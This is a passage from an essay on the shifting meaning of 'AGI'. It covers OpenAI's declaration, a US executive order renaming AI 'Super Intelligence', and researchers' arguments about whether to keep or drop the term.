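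When Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" four months later, the published terms no longer tied any payment or licence to such a declaration. His claim therefore cost neither company anything and, as far as the public terms show, he did not have to convince a panel. In the terms of Aguilera Briones's audit, OpenAI wrote the definition, stands to gain from the verdict and announced it through Brockman.

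### Superintelligence by executive order

The US government has since made the vocabulary more confusing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a technical term.

The order changes the name but not the legal definition. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the new term covers what a US statute already calls artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A program that recommends films fits this description, so a federal agency's use of the term "super intelligence" does not indicate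 how well a system performs.

The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order leaves open whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statute. No proposed definition seems to have been published by early December.

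Trump has also tried to extend the new name beyond the government, saying in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably need a formal process and could face a challenge on free-speech grounds. If the rule survived, a company's report to investors might describe an ordinary sales forecast as the work of super intelligence. Investors would then have to look for the tasks the product was tested on and the human baseline it was compared with, because every product would have the same label.

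### Dropping the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's main goal and to choose more specific goals. Two people who say they are working towards AGI may seem to agree even if one wants to automate offices and the other wants to understand how children learn. Aguilera Briones describes a stronger version of this view, in which better research couldn't produce an agreed definition because people disagree about which abilities are worth building. On that view, there is no answer to whether Astra is AGI.

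The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has replied that a vague target looks vaguer as one gets closer to it. A driver leaving Edinburgh can simply head for London for the first 300 miles, but needs an address at the edge of the city. In 1997 nobody needed to decide whether AGI meant matching the median worker or the best one, because Deep Blue couldn't do either's job. The choice matters for Astra because it probably writes better reports than many professionals but still can't do most freelance work well enough to be sure of getting paid.

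Irving's reply explains why people disagree more now, and it makes the disagreement weak evidence that AI has come closer to the target. It doesn't show that everyone had the same target in mind, which is what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt. The word is still useful for saying roughly where AI is heading over decades. When judging a particular model, it is better to state what the evidence supports, such as that Astra learns unfamiliar grid games in about as few moves as a typical person who finishes them.
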